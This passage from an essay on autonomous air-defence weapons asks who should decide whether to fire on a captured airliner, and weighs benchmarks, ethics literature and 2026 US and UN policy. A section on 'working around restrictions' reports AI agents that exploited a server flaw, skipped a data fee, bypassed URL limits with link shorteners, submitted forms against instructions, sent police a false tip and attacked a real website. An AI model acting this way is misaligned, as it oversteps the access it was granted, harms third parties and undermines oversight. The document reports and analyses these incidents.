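Real crews also get incomplete and conflicting reports. When *WARBENCH* removed 40% of the information in its scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Replacing 40% with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources lowered the score to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict. This would be dangerous if reports conflicted over whether passengers had retaken the cockpit from their captors.

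Models may also miss justified exceptions. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Advising a user is very different from controlling a missile, but a model that follows rules regardless of their merits would be more likely to miss an exception.

### Working around restrictions

Other evidence points the opposite way. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the cases involved a model that could not finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

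When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there and complete the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the required fee. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses for security, and several models used link-shortening services to get around the limit.

Other cases look more like misunderstandings. Researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

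*Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. According to a Russian account, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), it also cautioned that a model's own explanations cannot reliably establish its motives. So if an air-defence model's explanation was that it had fired to prevent a greater evil, investigators could not take that as proof of its motive.

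These cases are a reason to be cautious about letting a system reason about exceptions. Suppose its task is to protect the city, and the ban on firing at airliners stands in the way. An exception clause gives it a permitted way around the ban, and a system that tends to persist in its task might accept weak evidence that the clause applies. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic named "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind some earlier incidents.

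But no model in the October report broke a rule because it judged this the lesser evil. The models were general-purpose systems doing office and web tasks, and the report does not show how they would act if lives depended on the restriction. It also gives no error rate, since nobody knows how many times a model encountered a similar restriction and obeyed it. A model can work around only the limits it can access, so a separate program outside its access could still block it from firing.

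In the earlier incidents, some models were also wrong about whether their situation was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked a real company's website in four runs. Air-defence crews train on simulated attacks too, so a system that mistook a real airliner for part of an exercise could fire on it without treating the decision as an exception. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, added since the incidents, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human, but does not tell a model whether an aircraft is real.

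### How the error rates compare with the break-even rate

Under the earlier assumptions, with one real attack in 10,000 alarms, exceptions save lives only if defenders fire on fewer than about 0.095% of the harmless airliners that cause an alarm. None of the evidence above measures that rate.

| Evidence | Result | Why it cannot be compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries in 2003 | 2 allied aircraft shot down in about 41,000 sorties, or 0.005% | Most sorties never looked like an attack |
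| Requests to violate IHL | The best models failed to refuse fewer than 2% | The requests were openly unlawful |
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* | Civilian attacks in 16.7% to 66.7% of simulated wars | Each war involved many decisions |
| *WARBENCH* | Large models broke the law in 8% to 24% of relevant decisions | The scenarios covered many rules and were deliberately difficult |

The Patriot figure is too low for this comparison because it counts every sortie, including those that never looked like an attack. If only one sortie in a hundred had looked like an attack, two shootdowns would be an error rate of about 0.5%, five times the break-even rate. The language models' figures are far above the break-even rate, but they come from different tasks, so they do not show that a specialised air-defence system would fail.

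A direct test would have to be large. If a system faces n independent false alarms and never fires, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.095% only if

(1 − 0.00095)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 3,150 alarms. Even a perfect score on 136 scenarios would show only that the rate was below about 2.2%. The alarms would also have to differ in ways that matter, because a system that passes one scenario 3,150 times may still fail the next.

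The system would need much less testing if it considered firing only after strong evidence of a capture. If one alarm in a hundred were real, the break-even rate would be 9.6%, and handling 30 false alarms without a mistake would be enough to show that the system met it. But engineers would need good evidence that one alarm in a hundred was real, and the false alarms in the test would have to be as convincing as the one on Korean Air Flight 85.

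Engineers could build many of these tests from recordings of real airliners that flew off course or lost radio contact. Missed exceptions are much harder to measure, because attackers have rarely used airliners as weapons. Testers would have to invent most of the attacks, so the results would mainly show how well the system recognised invented ones. If it recognised half of real attacks instead of 95%, the break-even rate for false exceptions would fall from 0.095% to 0.05%.

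The human rate is just as uncertain. The studies measured how many deaths officers would accept, and the inquiries examined crews that had already made a mistake. Neither measured how often an officer would fire on a harmless airliner that seemed to be under enemy control, so a machine's rate can't be compared with a measured human one.

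## Who should decide on an exception when a weapon acts by itself?

Even without comparable error rates for officers and machines, a state has to decide who may make exceptions before it switches on an autonomous air-defence system. It has four main options:

- a fixed ban, under which the system never fires on an airliner and nobody can override it
- an override, under which the system keeps the same ban but a commander can order it to fire
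- listed exceptions, which officials approve in advance and the system applies by itself
- machine judgement, under which the system decides for itself whether a case justifies an exception

When there is time and every radio works, a commander with an override can stop the captured airliner from hitting the shelter. A weapon with a list of exceptions can also stop it if the list covers the case, but a weapon under a fixed ban cannot. A weapon that judges for itself would probably fire, though nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

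### When communications fail

A fixed ban works the same way with or without a radio link, so an enemy gains nothing by jamming the link. The enemy also cannot forge an override order, because the system accepts none. The ban applies only to the weapon it is built into, so a commander could still use a manually operated missile battery if one were nearby.

An override is useless if the crew cannot reach anyone with the authority to use it. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that a weapon that has to "phone home" for moral guidance loses two of its main military advantages, speed and the ability to work without reliable communications. He expects military communications satellites to be among the first targets in a war between major industrial powers. An air-defence crew may sit beside its launcher while the officer who can authorise an exception is far away. The Iranian operator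 who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 could not reach his command centre and fired anyway, so a rule that requires permission may need a physical lock that prevents firing without it.

A broken link prevents false exceptions as well as justified ones. If the link fails equally often in real attacks and false alarms, the break-even rate for false exceptions stays at 0.095%. But an enemy has a reason to jam the link during a real attack. Suppose the crew can reach the commander in only half of real attacks but in 98% of false alarms. The override then saves lives on balance only if the commander, once reached, fires on fewer than about 0.048% of harmless airliners.

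Listed exceptions solve only part of this problem. The system can apply them in seconds without asking anyone, but it needs a radio to check some of their conditions, such as whether the crew has reported armed captors or whether any fighter can reach the aircraft. Engineers must decide in advance how the system treats a condition it cannot check because the enemy has jammed the radio. If it treats the condition as unmet, it cannot use the exception when the link fails. If it treats the condition as met, jamming could help to get a harmless airliner shot down, which an enemy might want so that the defenders take the blame.

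A system that judges for itself would not need a separate default for each missing fact. It might infer from the flight path and radio silence that captors are probably in control, but it could be wrong, and nobody could check its reasoning with ten seconds left.

Engineers could combine these arrangements, letting the system handle clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a person. Sparrow objects that recognising a moral question as difficult takes as much moral understanding as answering it. If people cannot trust a machine's judgements, they cannot trust it to notice when those judgements are unreliable. This objection is good against a system that refers only the cases it finds hard, but weaker against one that refers every case involving an airliner, because that system only has to classify the aircraft. The commander would, however, receive many more calls, nearly all of them about harmless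 flights.

### A machine that may only refuse

A more limited kind of machine judgement would let a system hold fire on moral grounds but never fire when a rule forbids it. Engineers could add this ability to a fixed ban, an override or a list.

Leveringhaus argues that autonomous weapons prevent people from revising a decision to kill at the point where the weapon applies force. A soldier ordered to shoot can still decide not to. This is a reason to want a machine that could refuse, because it would restore some of that flexibility, although software rather than a person would revise the decision.

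The ability to refuse would be valuable if the passengers were breaking down the cockpit door. A system that only applied the list would fire, but one that could refuse might recognise what was happening and wait.

But the system could not save the shelter if its software banned firing on airliners, since it could never break the ban. It could also hold fire when it should shoot. Suppose an enemy bomber is approaching the shelter with only soldiers on board. The rules allow the system to fire, but it gives too much weight to the chance that the crew are unwilling conscripts, so it holds fire and the people in the shelter die.

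How much these errors matter depends on what each shot protects. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the shots that the rules allow would destroy a harmless airliner with 80 people on board, and that the system would refuse 90% of those. Its refusals would save an average of 0.072 lives per permitted shot. If each of the other shots saves 20 people, letting the system refuse does more good than harm only when it wrongly refuses fewer than about 0.36% of them, or one in 280. If each saves only one person on average, the limit rises to about 7%. So the power of refusal, though cautious where holding fire does little harm, is dangerous where a shot is the last defence of a crowded building.

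An enemy could also exploit a system that errs only by not firing. The captors might broadcast, in the pilot's voice, that the passengers had retaken the cockpit.

Absolutists have the least trouble accepting a machine whose only discretion is to refuse to fire, because on their view holding fire is not murder. Anyone who thinks, like Frowe, that preventing the greater harm can be a duty will find it harder to accept. One remedy would be to let a commander overrule the machine when the rules allow the shot, so that the refusal stands only if the commander agrees or cannot be reached in time. That would save some people from wrong refusals, but not when only seconds remained.

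### Who answers for a mistake

When people ask who is responsible, they may want to know whom to blame, whom to punish or who should pay. Under three of the arrangements it is fairly clear where to start looking.

| Arrangement | False exception | Missed exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban | Cannot happen, although the system may still mistake an airliner for a bomber | Officials who approved the ban |
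| Override | The commander who ordered the shot, and anyone whose carelessness misled the commander | The commander who refused, or officials who relied on a link that failed |
| Listed exceptions | Officials who approved a bad entry, or whoever let the system run on bad data | Officials who left the case off the list |
| Machine judgement | Disputed | Disputed |

A commander who wrongly orders a shot at an airliner may face a war crimes trial, but one who holds fire has broken no rule and would be unlikely to face trial, even if 800 people died. An override therefore gives commanders a personal reason to hold fire even when an exception is justified. People who fear false exceptions more may welcome this, but it puts people like those in the shelter at greater risk.

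When a weapon makes the judgement itself, there may be nobody to hold responsible for a killing, a problem known as the responsibility gap. According to an argument that Leveringhaus sets out but rejects, nobody can foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do, so blaming its manufacturer or programmer for an unforeseen killing would be unfair, and blaming the weapon would make no sense. If killing in war is permissible only when someone can be held responsible for it, such killings are wrong. Sparrow helped to develop this argument but now calls it controversial. He suspects that it assumes a richer kind of autonomy than some planned weapons will have.

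In one reply, Leveringhaus argues that whether a killing is permissible may depend on the target and not on the killer. If the target is liable to attack, the killing could be justified even though nobody can be held responsible for it. This argument may justify killing an enemy tank crew, but it cannot justify a lesser-evil exception, because the passengers have done nothing to lose their rights.

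His more useful reply is that the people who deploy the weapon know it may behave in unforeseen ways, and they impose that risk on everyone in the area. A commander who activates a system that may break rules on its own judgement can hardly claim to be surprised when it does. This seems right, but it makes the commander answerable for taking a risk, not for deciding that these 80 people should die. The passengers' families could ask a commander who used an override why the passengers had to be killed, but officials who relied on a machine's judgement could perhaps explain only why they trusted it.

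A state can pay compensation even if nobody is to blame. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. He was charged with murdering 17 civilians. The United States compensated the victims' families even though he had acted outside the chain of command. A state could likewise make the amends that Johnson thinks a justified killing may require, whichever arrangement it chose.

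Heller thinks critics greatly overstate these gaps. He argues that autonomous weapons only execute targeting rules that people gave them, even when they behave in ways nobody foresaw, so a human, not the weapon, has always decided to kill. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, call observations like this "true but incomplete", because AI systems also learn from training data and frequent updates make them hard to verify. Sparrow adds that the more people praise a weapon's capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it only transmits its user's intentions.

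Heller's account fits listed exceptions well, because the system carries out a decision that officials have already made. It fits machine judgement less well, because officials who choose a system to judge exceptions have not judged the exceptions themselves. Sparrow's definition of "autonomous" supports this distinction. He restricts the word to systems so complex that, even when they work perfectly, people cannot be certain what they will attack or why. He therefore excludes simpler automatic weapons such as the Phalanx, and an air-defence system with a short list of exceptions might well belong in the same group.

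### Respect for the people killed

Sparrow's main objection to autonomous weapons would apply even if they made no mistakes. He starts from Nagel's account of hostility as a relation between people. Someone who chooses a target has to acknowledge that this person might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine makes the choice, that relation is missing, and in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live.

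Sparrow recognises that this works only if the machine does the killing. If the weapon is a tool, the relation is between the officer who launches it and the people who die. The officer may not know who they will be, but that is also true of someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

Sparrow therefore adds an argument from convention. Some treatment is disrespectful because people widely understand it that way. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies, but it is still wrong. He cites a survey in which the public was very hostile to letting robots kill people, and takes this to mean that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. He concludes that this is enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons, though he admits the case is weaker than their critics might like.

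The survey only weakly supports that conclusion. People may dislike armed robots because they expect them to malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, rather than because of the disrespect. In that case, their hostility could fade as the weapons became more reliable.

The argument also fits the airliner case poorly. By Nagel's principle, nothing about the passengers could justify killing them, whether a person or a machine fires. But a commander could think about them as people before deciding. That might matter to their families, and it is a reason to prefer an override when there is time for one. With ten seconds left, a commander could do little more than press a button.

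### Systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz are more concerned with what happens when killing becomes a system than with any single killing. They object to what they call intensified systematisation, in which classifying, calculating and eliminating targets efficiently become the overriding aims. They do not object to all organisation in war, and they accept that the laws of war are themselves a system that limits violence.

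They argue that this degrades the people targeted, because a fixed category hides differences between individuals that should affect whether they are attacked. One of their historical examples is the Second Boer War, in which the British measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. People the British classed as hostile had no chance to show that they were innocent. Systematic killing also degrades those who carry it out. Once superiors have authorised the killing and it has become routine, they lose the sense that they are making moral decisions.

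The worry about categories applies directly to listed exceptions, even though an air-defence system that protects a city is very different from a colonial campaign, and a fixed ban uses a category to spare people. An airliner that meets the five conditions belongs to the category of aircraft the system may destroy, and the passengers fighting at the cockpit door have no way to show that their flight is different. The worry about routine applies as well. Ministers would probably agonise over the first exception they approved, but after the system had applied the list several times, they might treat each new shootdown as routine. A state could guard against this by suspending the exception after each use until ministers approved it again, but the city would be without the exception in the meantime.

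### Comparison with actual soldiers

Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imagined soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. Decades of psychological research show that biases, emotions and physical limits distort human decisions, especially in combat. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than soldiers ever have. He would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification".

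The *Vincennes* case supports his point about facts, because the crew misreported what their computer had recorded correctly. Comparing the computer with an ideal crew would have hidden this advantage.

Sparrow answers that doing better than soldiers is the wrong standard. If one unit negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other units kill three. People can reasonably demand that soldiers never deliberately or negligently attack civilians, even though soldiers often fail to meet that demand. Anyone who deploys a machine they expect to break the rules, on the grounds that it will break them less often than soldiers do, cares only about the number of deaths.

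This is convincing about deliberate and negligent killing. But some mistakes happen even when everyone takes proper care, and nobody can demand that a crew or a machine never make one. If a state has to choose between two careful ways of defending a city, it seems right to prefer the one that mistakenly kills fewer people. Sparrow accepts that machines might distinguish targets more reliably than people in restricted settings, such as air combat or submarine warfare, where military targets are easy to recognise. A captured airliner is harder to recognise because it looks civilian and only its use has changed.

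Sparrow also rejects an argument from consent, which holds that civilians in a war zone might prefer machines to poorly trained soldiers. He replies that an army coerces their choice when it threatens them with one or the other. The residents of the defended city are in a better position to choose, since their own side is protecting them, but the passengers are not, because either choice puts them at risk and nobody will ask them.

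Renic and Schwarz accept that real soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, fear and hatred, but think this leaves out "cold violence", the calculated killing found in some of history's worst episodes. A machine without anger would not prevent that kind of killing and might speed it up. A fair comparison is therefore between a flawed soldier and a machine programmed by a flawed government, not an ideal one. A government that values enemy lives too little could write that into a list of exceptions, and every weapon using the list would apply it without hesitation.

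### US policy

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the same phrase into law.

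CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum also required a review every year after that. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned against a revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have been public by early December.

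A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, without announcing it, also shows where policy may be heading. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, one chapter describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

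The Pentagon's position on responsibility is close to Heller's. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it said responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

### The treaty talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

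On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. In the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the elements require control and human judgement, and measures on risk reduction, responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which draws on the Washington Post, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a requirement that a human verify AI-identified targets before a strike. They also removed the words "predictably" and "reliably" and a provision on ethics.

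The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will keep developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. More than 95 states supported a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Supporters could try to hold the negotiations in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

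The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Anews reports that it wants a binding treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The ICRC (2026) would also limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

### What the texts say about exceptions

Neither the US directive nor the elements as the chair described them provide for breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. The directive requires people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense. A commander could still override a software ban stricter than the law if the rules of engagement allowed it, but the directive would not excuse a commander who shelled the captors' village.

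The ICRC's proposals would settle more of the airliner case. The ban on unpredictable weapons would probably exclude a system that judged exceptions for itself. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would rule out a listed exception for airliners, but it might still allow a commander's override, because a commander who orders the shot has selected the target in person. The verification requirement that the United States and Russia removed would also have favoured an override, because a human would have had to check the target before each strike.

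Without such provisions, the decision rests on "human judgement", and states disagree about what that requires. Russia told the September meeting that each state should decide on the forms and methods of human control. Turkey said, in a statement recorded by the United Nations, that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control over a weapon. On that reading, a government could satisfy it with a fixed ban, an override or a list that officials had approved years earlier. A government that let its weapons judge exceptions could even argue that its officials had used their judgement when they decided to trust them.
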